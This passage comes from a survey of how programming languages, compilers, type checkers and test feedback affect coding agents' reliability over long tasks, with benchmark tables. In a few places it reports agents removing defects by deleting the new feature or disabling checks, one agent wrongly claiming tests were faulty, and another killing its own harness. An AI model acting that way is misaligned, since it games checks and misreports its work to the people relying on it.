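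These loops occurred on 71 of the 100 problems, and the five worst problems contributed only 16% of them. Their frequency depends heavily on the model, and the 92% figure applies only to Gemma on OCaml. GPT-5.5's first version was correct on 90 of the Python problems. In OCaml, its first version failed every test on 27 problems, but the agent nearly always recovered, repeating a stuck step only 13 times across all 100 problems. It still used extra tokens in OCaml.

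Gemma also wasted effort in Python, but in a different way. It often wrote a correct program almost immediately and then kept rewriting it, usually to tidy the code or make it faster. In one case, a rewrite broke the program, and Gemma repaired it, broke it again and submitted the broken version. This rewriting increased Gemma's effort in Python, the baseline for the comparison, so the extra effort measured for OCaml understates how much harder that language was for Gemma. Needless rewrites would also be dangerous on a long task, because each one could break something that later stages need.

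### A small Git in thirteen languages

*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, published by the programmer Yusuke Endoh in March 2026, compared far more languages on a single task. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, built a much simplified version of Git, which developers use to track changes to their code. In the first stage it wrote commands to start a project, save changes and list them. In the second it added commands to compare versions and restore old ones. The agent could run the tests for both stages. The task needed no outside libraries, and Endoh replaced Git's usual hash function with a custom one so that languages with the usual one built in would have no advantage.

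Each language had 20 trials. These are the average times and costs:

| Language | First stage | Second stage | Total cost | Final lines of code | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 33 s | 40 s | $0.36 | 219 | 40/40 |
| Python | 33 s | 42 s | $0.38 | 235 | 40/40 |
| JavaScript | 36 s | 45 s | $0.39 | 248 | 40/40 |
| Go | 48 s | 54 s | $0.50 | 324 | 40/40 |
| Java | 64 s | 51 s | $0.50 | 303 | 40/40 |
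| Rust | 54 s | 60 s | $0.54 | 303 | 38/40 |
| Perl | 84 s | 46 s | $0.55 | 315 | 40/40 |
| OCaml | 81 s | 47 s | $0.58 | 216 | 40/40 |
| Lua | 96 s | 47 s | $0.58 | 398 | 40/40 |
| Scheme | 67 s | 64 s | $0.60 | 310 | 40/40 |
| TypeScript | 70 s | 63 s | $0.62 | 310 | 40/40 |
| C | 65 s | 91 s | $0.74 | 517 | 40/40 |
| Haskell | 74 s | 100 s | $0.74 | 224 | 39/40 |

With two versions that added a type checker to Python and Ruby, this came to 600 attempts at a stage. Three failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust failures, the agent claimed that the tests were wrong, although it had passed them in the other Rust trials. Three failures are too few to compare languages. Even a language that passed all 40 stages could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%, higher than the 5% observed in Rust.

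The costs differ by a factor of two. As in the contest problems, shorter code wasn't necessarily cheaper, since the OCaml and Haskell programs were among the shortest but cost much more than the Ruby one. Endoh works on the Ruby language and warns readers of this bias, but the full logs and code are public, and Python and JavaScript did almost as well as Ruby.

The ranking changed between the two stages. OCaml took about two and a half times as long as Python in the first stage but only 13% longer in the second, and Lua and Perl narrowed the gap similarly. C and Haskell fell slightly further behind. Endoh suggests that part of the early gap comes from the configuration files that some languages need when a project starts. An agent creates these files only once, so they would add little to the total time over fifty stages. The second stage also required different features from the first, so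 two stages can't show how the gap would develop.

Endoh also raises the objection that the task is too small, since static types should help more in larger programs. Endoh doesn't dispute this, but points out that it is difficult to design a large task that is fair to so many languages. One reader added that the test favours new projects, whereas static types can help a lot when someone changes a complex existing one. The finished programs have 200 to 500 lines and the agent built them in one to three minutes, which is far too short for an early design mistake to cause trouble many stages later.

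### Larger programs

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, looked at larger programs. Acher asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build complete chess engines. The main set of 29 engines covers 17 languages, from common choices for such a program, such as C, Python and Rust, to unusual ones, such as COBOL, SQL and the typesetting language LaTeX. Chess suits this kind of comparison because anyone can check an engine in any language against published counts of the legal moves from standard positions.

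Coding agents built at least one working engine in each of the 17 languages, not counting Mojo, where the only attempt fell short. The effort varied far more than in the short tasks. A typical first version in a mainstream language took a few prompts and cost an estimated $2 to $30. In the more exotic languages, an engine took roughly 25 to 50 prompts and cost roughly $60 to $480, and more than 40% of the prompts were for debugging.

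The strongest engines, rated between 1900 and 2100 on the Elo scale used in chess, were all in mainstream compiled languages. Compiled engines can usually examine more positions per second, so they would play better even if agents wrote every language equally well. *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, a 2026 comparison of three agents writing parallel algorithms, found something similar on a smaller scale. The code was mostly correct in Julia, Python and C++, and differed mainly in speed.

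Acher and Jézéquel list six factors that they couldn't separate from the language, including how well the model knew it, chance differences between sessions, the budget, and the choice of features, which tended to vary with the language. They therefore don't present their results as a causal ranking of languages. A person also decided when to step in and when to stop, so the number of prompts reflects that person's judgement as well as the agent's difficulties and can't be converted into a drift rate.

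### Working through another language

An agent told to write in one language may do some of its work in another. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the contest problems it had to solve in OCaml, 19% in Rust and 18% in Java. The Python code was sometimes a quick calculation and sometimes a complete draft. On one hard OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring the mathematics in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first try.

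In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents simple exercises, such as sorting a list, in four deliberately strange languages that the agents hardly knew. One was Brainfuck, whose programs use eight symbols to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Each agent worked through 80 problems in one session, with up to three submissions per problem. To solve a problem, an agent had to pass six hidden tests.

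The strongest agents mostly didn't write Brainfuck at all. They wrote Python programs that produced it. A very small example looks like this:

```python
# Writes a Brainfuck program that prints the letter A (character 65).
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

The output is 65 plus signs, which raise a memory cell from 0 to 65, and a full stop, which prints it. In a real solution, the Python program also keeps track of which cell holds which value, which is very hard to do by hand. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. It then wrote a Python generator, and the 24,500-character program it produced passed.

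When Sharma and colleagues forbade the agents from writing generators in Python, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents needed a familiar language to work in, but it didn't have to be Python. They solved 63 and 77 problems respectively with generators in JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with generators in Rust.

Telling weaker agents to use generators wasn't enough. With that written advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 problems. It solved 64 when the researchers supplied working helper code that contained no solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fewer than ten either way.

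The session is long, with 80 problems, but each problem is separate, so a failure doesn't affect the next one. Useful helper functions stay in the workspace and make later problems easier. On a growing project, the same approach could make later work harder. A later change may be simple if the agent keeps its generator, but if it keeps only the 24,500 characters of output, whoever makes the change has to edit them by hand or start again.

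The language an agent is assigned can therefore differ from the one it works in. A good result in an obscure language may mostly reflect how well the agent writes Python. Tests over HTTP can't detect this, because a server behaves the same from outside whatever the agent used to build it. A tester would have to inspect the files and the record of commands, and decide beforehand whether other languages are allowed. Allowing them is closer to ordinary work, where Python is usually available, while forbidding them shows what the agent can do in the assigned language alone. On Brainfuck, this choice changed the score by more than half.

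### How extra attempts can turn into failed runs

On contest problems, agents used more tokens in Rust but succeeded almost as often, while their long sessions were shorter in Rust. These findings are compatible. Suppose an agent has three attempts at each stage, as in the web-server sessions, and each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success in one imaginary language and a 70% chance in another.

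| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 80% | 70% |
| Average attempts per stage | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Stages passed within three attempts | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Runs that pass 50 stages | 67% | 25% |

On a single stage, language Y takes about 12% more attempts, and the success rates are so close that a test with 100 problems would probably miss the difference. Over 50 stages, the agent completes the task less than half as often in Y. So the nearly equal success rates in the contest problems can't rule out a difference in drift rate that would matter on a long task. Extra work may even be an early sign of such a difference, if it comes from mistakes that the agent had to repair.

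Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that keeps submitting the same faulty OCaml gains nothing from a third try, so results in the harder language would be worse than this calculation suggests. But agents don't always use extra tokens for repairs. GPT-5.5 used 30% more tokens in Java than in Python with hardly any debugging, and there is no reason to expect those extra tokens to lead to failures.

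The contrast between short and long tasks could also come from differences in the tasks and models. The long sessions used web servers and open-weight models, while the contest problems used small algorithms and included two closed models. Rust web servers may simply be harder for agents than Rust algorithms, however long the session. Sobal and colleagues didn't test each turn on its own, starting from a reference state, in each language. Their results therefore can't show whether agents find the individual requests harder in Rust or have more trouble building on their own earlier work.

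Newer long-session tests haven't filled this gap. The 5,600 requests that Cuadron and Gupta assembled come from 140 projects, all in Python. Their method also makes it hard to add other languages. They take each request from a real change in a project's history and grade the agent's work with tests the developers wrote for that project's code, so a Rust version would require translating both the project and its tests. The web-server tests need no translation, but so far they have covered only three languages and one kind of program.

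## What compilers, type checkers and tests change

Some of the gap between Rust and Python in the long web-server sessions may come from Rust's strict compiler. To measure such effects, researchers keep the language fixed and change only the checks or the feedback the agent gets from them. In experiments from 2026, detailed test reports made the largest difference. Compilers mainly increased the number of programs that compiled, and type checkers helped only in some settings.

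### From an error to a repair

A check lowers the drift rate only if it detects an error and reports it in a form the agent can use, and the agent then repairs it. Suppose an agent makes an error at 10% of stages, its checks detect 60% of those errors, and it repairs 80% of the errors detected. The share of stages that still fail is

0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.052

The checks would raise the share of runs that pass 20 stages from 12% to 34%. If the agent repaired every error the checks reported, the failure rate would fall only to 4.0%, because the checks would miss two errors in five. If the checks detected every error and the agent repaired 80% of them, the rate would be 2.0%.

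Checks can also cause errors, because an agent may respond to an irrelevant warning by changing working code. If this spoiled 3% of the stages that would otherwise have been correct, it would add 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.027 to the failure rate, raising it to 7.9%. If it spoiled a little over 5% of those stages, the checks would do more harm than good.

Checks can only catch errors if the agent runs them. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations that Amazon staff had with Kiro's coding agents in the first half of 2026. Depending on the model, the agents ran the built-in static checks in only 3% to 22% of conversations. These figures don't include compilers or tests that the agents may have run in other ways. In the contest problems, Gemma also once submitted a program it had just broken, although it could have run every test.

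### Detailed and bare test reports

Sobal and colleagues found that agents passed up to 12 times more turns when they could see test failures and try again. GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness averaged 4.5 turns when the first failure ended the run, and 57.0 when it had up to three attempts per turn and detailed failure messages. All 26 combinations of model and harness improved significantly, though by very different amounts. In the Mini-SWE harness, GLM-5 improved only from 6.2 turns to 15.1.

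To separate the effect of the messages from that of extra attempts, the researchers kept the number of attempts the same and varied the detail in the report. A detailed report might show that a request returned code 404 instead of 201. A medium one included only a pass or fail for each test, and a minimal one showed only that something had failed. With minimal reports, every model averaged fewer than 11 turns, with GLM-5 falling from 57.0 to 10.7 and Qwen3.5-122B from 39.4 to 2.8.

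GLM-5's drift rate in OpenCode was about 18% per turn with no retries, 9% with retries after minimal failure reports and 1.2% with retries after detailed ones, assuming a constant hazard and allowing for the cap of 101 turns. The same tests produced the reports and graded the turn, so they detected every error that affected the grade. These rough figures imply that the agent repaired about half of its failures when told only that something was wrong and over 90% when given details of the failure.

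Agents rarely have such complete tests in ordinary work. If GLM-5's tests had detected 60% of its errors and it had repaired them equally well, its drift rate would have been about 8%, or an average of 11 to 12 turns. Incomplete tests with excellent messages would then have reduced drift about as much as complete tests with almost no message.

Sobal and colleagues also allowed up to ten retries per turn. The stronger models improved most over the first five attempts and then levelled off. With more retries, a larger share of failures came from outside the code, so the plateau doesn't show that the remaining bugs were too hard to fix. In one set of runs, for example, Nemotron Super killed its own harness in 11 of 20 scenarios by using too broad a command to stop processes.

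*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes a similar contrast on a few repair tasks. Generic feedback made an agent rewrite its code without improving it, while feedback that identified the root cause led to consistent improvement. The researchers chose the tasks partly by how the feedback had worked, so these case studies don't estimate the usual effect.

### What a compiler fixes

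*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models on 699 small programming tasks in C. Each model was tested with a single attempt and no compiler, and also with up to five attempts in which a program compiled its code and returned any errors. With compiler feedback, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

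Some of this gain must come from the extra attempts. A version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters improved the most, from 18.0% to 97.4%. Its second program typically shared almost no text with its first, so it seems to have started again instead of repairing the reported error. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, kept most of its code between the first two attempts and improved from 92.0% to 99.9%.

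A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Kjellberg and colleagues mostly judged the programs by their similarity to a human solution, which can't establish that they work. They also checked three tasks by hand, for a total of 48 programs in each condition:

| Result | One attempt, no compiler | Up to five attempts with compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
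| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

Programs that didn't compile are counted as incorrect. With the compiler, 12 fewer programs failed to compile, but only four more were correct, a difference that the researchers don't consider significant. Any comparison between languages should report both figures, because compilation alone would make the compiler look far more useful than it was, and correctness alone would hide the errors it removed. This is especially important because languages differ in how much they check before a program can run.

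The compiler helped most when its error message pointed to a specific repair. On the tasks where it made the most difference, syntax errors fell by about 75% and references to undefined functions by 87%, but the number of programs written in the wrong language fell by only 44%. *PROBE* (2026) also found that compiler feedback reduced wrong outputs much less than compile errors, and suggests that Rust's detailed messages make its compile errors easier to fix.

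Hiding feedback can also affect whether the finished code works. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents wrote programs that search other code for bugs. Their pass rates on the same 300 tasks were substantially lower when the researchers hid the results of building and running those programs. False alarms also rose, from 2 of 78 saved alerts to 16 of 64. The agents lost both the compiler's messages and the results of running their code, so the drop in pass rates can't be attributed to either one.

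### Type checkers switched on and off

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on types, reported in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*. They used Shplait, a small teaching language whose type checker they could switch off. They made six broken versions of each of ten working programs, with a single type error in each version. In one, a calculation subtracted a number from a whole tree instead of from the tree's height. An agent running the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder 14B tried to repair each version ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,400 trials.

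In one condition, the agent saw only failing tests. In the others, it first saw a type error that gave a bare description of the conflict, the place where the checker detected it, or every expression involved. The agent repaired more programs when the error gave more detail, and type errors appeared to help more than test failures alone. The tests and the type checker both detected every error, since every broken program failed at least five tests, so the difference came from the information they reported. Even the type checker's usual message pointed to the wrong line in 21 of the 60 programs, in one case 44 lines from the mistake.

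Krishnamurthi and Flatt started with correct programs and put one type error in each. When the agent fixed the type error, the program passed all its tests 97.9% of the time. There was usually nothing else to fix, so this result doesn't mean that 97.9% of agent-written programs that pass a type checker are correct.

In two versions of Endoh's small-Git task, the agent also had to write type annotations and check them, with mypy for Python or Steep for Ruby.

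| Version | First stage | Second stage | Total cost | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 33 s | 42 s | $0.38 | 40/40 |
| Python with mypy | 53 s | 73 s | $0.57 | 40/40 |
| Ruby | 33 s | 40 s | $0.36 | 40/40 |
| Ruby with Steep | 105 s | 82 s | $0.84 | 40/40 |

Python took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long with mypy, and Ruby 2.0 to 3.2 times as long with Steep. Some of the extra time went into writing type annotations, which made the finished programs about 40% longer. Endoh suggests that the slowdown was larger for Ruby because the model had seen less code that uses Steep.

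These results measure the overhead of type checking, but they can't show whether it makes agents more reliable. The agent passed all 80 stages without a type checker, so there were no failures for one to prevent. The agent could also run the tests, which would have exposed most type errors in the code they covered. Endoh points out that type errors may remain in untyped code that no test reaches.

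*Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a talk by the team behind the Python type checker Pyrefly, reports that type checking raised agents' success rate from about 80% to 84% on a company's internal projects, eliminating about a fifth of the failures. Most of those projects had type annotations. Type checking made no meaningful difference on well-known open-source projects with few annotations, where agents often left the task to fix type errors in neighbouring code. The two sets of tasks also used different type checkers and models, so the annotations may not fully explain the difference. The talk doesn't give the number of tasks, so it is hard to judge whether the four-point gain could be due to chance.

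The Pyrefly team also found that agents did best when the checker ran after every edit and its results arrived as a separate message. When the checker ran once at the end, the agents never went back to fix anything. A language whose compiler runs on every build gives this early feedback without extra setup, but only if the agent builds often.

### Errors that static checks miss

Suppose the booking service should let people cancel free of charge until 24 hours before the start, and charge 10 euros after that. An agent writes:

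```python
def cancellation_fee(hours_before_start: float) -> int:
    return 0 if hours_before_start < 24 else 10
```

The comparison is reversed, so the code charges people who cancel a week ahead but not those who cancel at the last minute. The types are correct, and a Rust version with the same mistake would compile. No static check can find this error unless someone has given it the rule. A test can find it, but only if it is based on the specification. *TDD inside the agent loop* warns that a test derived from the code's own logic can never fail when the code is wrong. If the agent misread the rule, it may write a test that expects the wrong fee.

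Type checkers also miss many ordinary bugs. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites a study in which TypeScript and Flow, two type systems for JavaScript, detected only 60 of 400 bugs (15%). If a check detected 15% of an agent's errors and the agent repaired 80% of those, a failure rate of 10% per stage would fall only to 8.8%. Agents' errors may differ from the bugs in that study.

Linter feedback can also reduce warnings without improving the software. In *LintEval* (2026), three rounds of linter feedback removed more warnings from all three tested models' code, but slightly fewer of the revised programs worked. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared types of feedback on 15 hard coding tasks. Revision after a model's review solved 13 tasks, with or without a linter's output. When the reviewer saw the errors from running tests, revision solved 14 and token use fell by more than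 half. Each condition ran only once, so the extra solved task is weak evidence of an improvement.

Feedback about rules that the code doesn't reveal can make a much larger difference. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Some broke rules such as a ban on console output in part of the project. Three models tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each defect and the goal of the repair. The agents couldn't compile or run tests. These are the shares of runs that removed every defect, compiled and kept the new feature:

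| Model | Alone | With the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

When the defect was visible in the code, the models repaired it in nearly every run without help. Most of the gain came from defects they could recognize only if they knew the project's rules. The checker, which Wynter's company sells, detected all 31 defects, but teams should not expect that from checkers in general. Nine free static tools, including the standard compilers and linters for the projects' five languages, found 8 of the 31 with their default settings. A stricter language would therefore have prevented few of these defects.

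One group of agents was also told to look for problems, while the other was told to fix a given list. Some of the difference between the groups may come from those instructions. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) shows how to separate out that effect by including a placebo group that gets general instructions about feedback but no report.

A repair can remove the defect and still be worthless. Working alone, the largest model got rid of the defects in 44 of 125 runs by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file. Agents can also make a warning disappear by switching off the check. A tester who looks only for the warning would count both as repairs.

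### Agents reviewing their own work

An agent can also check its own code by rereading it for mistakes. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, using 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. In each pair, the developers' first change did what it was meant to but introduced a defect, which the second change fixed, typically about three months later. The agent received only the task behind the first change. Hidden tests then checked both whether it had completed that task and whether it had avoided the defect.

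On average, 11 models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but they both completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined rate, 24.5%. In one case, an agent had to change the order in which a Python library did two things. The obvious solution reads a generator twice, but a generator's values can be read only once. A one-line change prevents the problem, but all 11 models missed it.

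The researchers then described the defect to five of the models and asked them to fix it in the developers' code. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% on the combined measure when they had to anticipate the defect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second also requires the agent to complete the original task. But the gap is much too large for that requirement to explain, which suggests that these agents fail mainly at detecting the defect rather than repairing it.

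The benchmark contains only defects that the developers, and often their reviewers, missed. It measures how agents handle unusually well-hidden problems, so it may underestimate how many of their own everyday mistakes agents catch.

Patel, Liao and colleagues also tried telling the agent at the start to consider unstated edge cases, or asking it to review its finished work with the harness's own review command. The table shows how often each agent completed the original task, followed by how often it also avoided the defect:

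| Model | No extra instruction | Told to consider edge cases | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% / 18.4% | 82.5% / 31.6% | 69.8% / 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% / 24.5% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 68.4% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% / 17.0% | 44.8% / 13.7% | 57.1% / 18.4% |

Reviewing the work helped all three models avoid more of the later defects but made them less likely to complete their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell by nearly 15 points, which could end many long runs immediately, while the defects it avoided might not have caused trouble until much later. Similarly, when Wynter's agents were asked to review changes that contained no defect, they usually edited the code anyway.

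Reviews work better when the agent can test its suspicions. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents assigned to audit code used debuggers and programs that detect memory errors. They read the source for suspicious operations, wrote inputs to trigger them and repaired many of the defects they found, but they sometimes missed other instances of the same mistake in a single round. Supplying tools may not be enough. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, compared 90 attempts to build the same application and found that more reasoning was associated with better first versions, while access to testing tools was not. This was an observational study of one application, so it is weak evidence against testing tools in general.

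### When checks overlap

How much a compiler helps depends on which errors the agent's other checks already detect. Suppose tests detect 60% of an agent's errors and a compiler detects 30%. Together they detect 90% if they never detect the same error, but only 60% if the tests detect every error the compiler does. With the 10% error rate and 80% repair rate from before, adding the compiler lowers the drift rate from 5.2% to 2.8% in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

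The web-server comparison was close to the second case. In Python, JavaScript and Rust, the agent received a report of every error that the hidden tests could find. Rust's compiler could report some of those errors sooner, before they used up one of the three attempts, but it couldn't add to the errors eventually reported to the agent. The tests in Endoh's experiment similarly left mypy and Steep little to add. A strict compiler can lower the drift rate most when an agent has few tests, and neither experiment included long tasks with few tests.

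## Scores by language in benchmarks and working repositories

The most frequently quoted language scores come from benchmarks made from real software projects, with each language tested on projects written in that language. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than contest problems or building a miniature Git, but an agent that scores 75% in one language and 37% in another has also faced different bugs, code and tests.

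### From a bug report to a benchmark task

Most of these benchmarks follow the method of SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes the method's three stages. First, the builders collect pull requests from well-maintained projects. Second, they keep those that resolve a reported issue and change the project's tests. Third, they run the tests before and after the developers' fix, and keep the task only if some tests go from failing to passing. The agent starts from the code as it stood before the fix, and its change has to make those tests pass without breaking others.

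SWE-bench Multilingual extends this method to 300 hand-picked tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes two similar benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, and experts annotated and verified its tasks. SWE-PolyBench covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

Every task in these collections starts from the developers' code, so the scores resemble success on stages tested separately. Even a fair comparison of these scores wouldn't give a drift rate for each language.

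### Nine languages in SWE-bench Multilingual

*SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect recorded agent runs for training, breaks down its results on SWE-bench Multilingual by language. These are the scores after training on runs collected with its main method, averaged over three attempts:

| Language | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 75.2% |
| Java | 43 | 72.9% |
| PHP | 43 | 72.1% |
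| JavaScript | 31 | 71.0% |
| C++ | 12 | 69.4% |
| C | 30 | 68.9% |
| Ruby | 44 | 64.4% |
| TypeScript | 12 | 61.1% |
| Go | 42 | 37.3% |

Rust ranks first in the table, although models tended to get less far in Rust than in Python or JavaScript during the long web-server sessions. Most of the differences between languages are too small to interpret. With only 12 TypeScript tasks, the 95% interval for that score runs from roughly 35% to 85%, and *SWE-Trail* calls the breakdown descriptive. The score for C was 12 points lower with another way of collecting the training runs, a difference of fewer than four tasks.

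The low score for Go is harder to explain by chance in the choice of tasks. But the 42 projects cover nine languages, an average of fewer than five each, so one project with vague issues or unusual tests could account for much of the gap. In Endoh's small-Git experiment, by contrast, Claude Code passed all 40 stages in Go.

### How the mix of tasks can create a gap

A benchmark can show a gap between languages even when the language makes no difference to how well an agent performs. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones in both language P and language Q. If 70% of the benchmark's tasks in P are easy but only 30% of those in Q are, the agent will score about 62% in P and 38% in Q.

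| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language P | 70% of tasks, 80% solved | 30% of tasks, 20% solved | 62% |
| Language Q | 30% of tasks, 80% solved | 70% of tasks, 20% solved | 38% |

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the choice of tasks. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would make both scores more precise but would not narrow the gap. The task mix can also reverse a real advantage. If the agent were 10 points better in language Q on both easy and hard tasks, it would still score only 48% there.

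Benchmark builders can produce such a mix while trying to make their tasks harder. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) contains 202 tasks in 13 less common languages, including Haskell, Lua and Swift. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 81.5% of them per attempt. To remove easy tasks, the researchers had a smaller model try each one three times and dropped those it always solved. They kept some of the easy tasks if a language would otherwise have had fewer than 15, so languages that were short of hard tasks ended up with more easy ones.

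This kind of filter can also hide a real difference between languages. If the smaller model is much better at Swift than at Lua, it will solve more of the Swift tasks in all three attempts, and the filter will remove more of them. The remaining Swift and Lua tasks will then look closer in difficulty than a random sample would.

### SWE-Compass and the case for better tools

*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng et al., 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 tasks in ten languages, using the SWE-Agent and Claude Code harnesses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are low by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent scored 52.7% in Java, 45.7% in C# and 39.6% in Kotlin, but 26.3% in Python, 20.8% in Go and 17.2% in TypeScript.

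The researchers also compared how many turns the agents took. With Claude Code, runs in Java, Kotlin, JavaScript and C# were typically shorter and varied less in length, with similar or better success. In C, C++, Rust and Go, some runs were very long but achieved little, especially with SWE-Agent. Python runs varied widely. Xu and colleagues suggest that success depends more on whether a language's tools behave predictably and make faults easy to diagnose than on how difficult the code is to write.

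That explanation would fit the experiments in which detailed test reports helped agents so much, but SWE-Compass doesn't test it, because it didn't vary the tools while keeping the tasks the same. Harder tasks also take more turns in any language. Some of the scores fit the explanation badly. JavaScript and TypeScript tasks use the same commands to install packages and run tests, yet Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent scored more than twice as high in JavaScript (36.0%) as in TypeScript. SWE-Compass places C++ among the harder languages and JavaScript among the easier ones, but seven of the ten models scored higher in C++ than in JavaScript when run in SWE-Agent.

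The mix of tasks is at least as good an explanation. SWE-Compass covers eight kinds of work, and Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent scored 56.8% on questions about existing code but 24.5% on bug fixes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Python ranks in the middle partly because they drew tasks from older benchmarks with many difficult Python bugs.

### Large changes in LoLBench

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much bigger tasks. It gave agents 100 proposals for new features in 29 large projects, such as Kubernetes and the standard Java platform. On average, a proposal is about 5,000 words long, and the project's developers changed about 5,500 lines to implement it. The researchers combined six models with five harnesses to make 28 working agents. The two best, both running Claude Opus 5, each completed 14 of the 100 tasks.

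In six of the seven language groups, the median agent completed no tasks. The table shows the most tasks any one agent completed and the share of tests for new behaviour that passed, averaged over all 28 agents. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | Tasks | Projects | Most tasks completed by one agent | Average share of new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | 7 | 8 (32.0%) | 31.7% |
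| Java | 36 | 5 | 4 or 5 (11.1% or 13.9%) | 6.0% |
| Go | 18 | 7 | 2 (11.1%) | 13.5% |
| Rust | 8 | 4 | 1 (12.5%) | 46.3% |
| C and C++ | 7 | 3 | 1 (14.3%) | 48.5% |
| TypeScript | 4 | 1 | 0 | 21.7% |

The seventh group, C#, has two tasks. Some agents completed both, but 20 of the 28 completed neither.

Python is well ahead by completed tasks, but C and C++ come first by tests passed, followed by Rust, with Java last. The best scores for Rust and for C and C++ each rest on a single completed task. The shares of tests passed pool all of a language's tests, so one task with many tests can outweigh several others. How the tests run might also affect these shares. A Java test that refers to a class the agent never wrote won't compile, which can stop other tests in the same build from running, whereas a test that only feeds input to the finished program would fail alone. Peng, Wu and colleagues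 don't examine whether this happened.

The language labels are imprecise because the researchers assign one language to each project and apply it to all of that project's tasks. Of the 25 Python tasks, 18 come from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, much of which is written in C. Python's score, the highest of any language, may therefore partly reflect work in C. All four TypeScript tasks come from the TypeScript compiler, so TypeScript's score of zero reflects the agents' ability to change that compiler as much as their ability to write TypeScript.

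The ranking of harnesses also changes with the language. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code completed 32.0% of the Python tasks and OpenCode completed 8.0%. In C and C++, OpenCode completed 14.3% and Claude Code completed none, but the difference is again only one task.

### Other ways the task sets differ

Even when two sets have the same share of bug fixes, the fixes can differ in size. The developers' changes in Multi-SWE-bench average 224 lines but have a median of 64, because a few very large changes raise the average. In SWE-bench Multilingual, developers changed an average of 1.3 files per task. Dobrovolskii and colleagues note that its tasks had to have clear descriptions and unambiguous tests, which favours small changes. Such a rule would exclude more large changes from a language whose projects document their issues poorly.

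The amount of detail in the task description can affect scores more than most of the language differences in these benchmarks do. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 completed 34% of the tasks, up from 14%, when Peng, Wu and colleagues added a list of files and a specification of the interfaces from the developers' solution.

Test quality also varies between languages. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 58 projects in five languages and measured how much of the code their tests ran. The average was 79.7% of lines overall but only 31.3% for the Java projects, so agents could have made many mistakes in Java without losing points. The researchers then added tests until every project exceeded 85%. Checking tasks by hand doesn't remove all such faults. After an average of about four rounds of repair per task, Dobrovolskii and colleagues still dropped 35 of their remaining 237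 tasks following a final audit.

Benchmarks leave out many projects because they won't build in the isolated test environment. For SWE-Compass, automatic setup worked for only about 2% of candidate tasks, and 30 experts raised this to about 8%. The remaining tasks probably come from projects that are simpler to build than most. If builds fail more often in C++ than in Python, the C++ tasks will be a more selective sample, and the benchmark will understate how much trouble agents have with C++ builds.

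Contamination is a further problem, because a model trained on the developers' fix may reproduce it. Python tasks from older benchmarks have been public for years, which could raise Python scores relative to scores on newer tasks in other languages. Agents can also find the fix in the project's own history. *Intern-S2-Preview* changed the test environment of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to prevent this.

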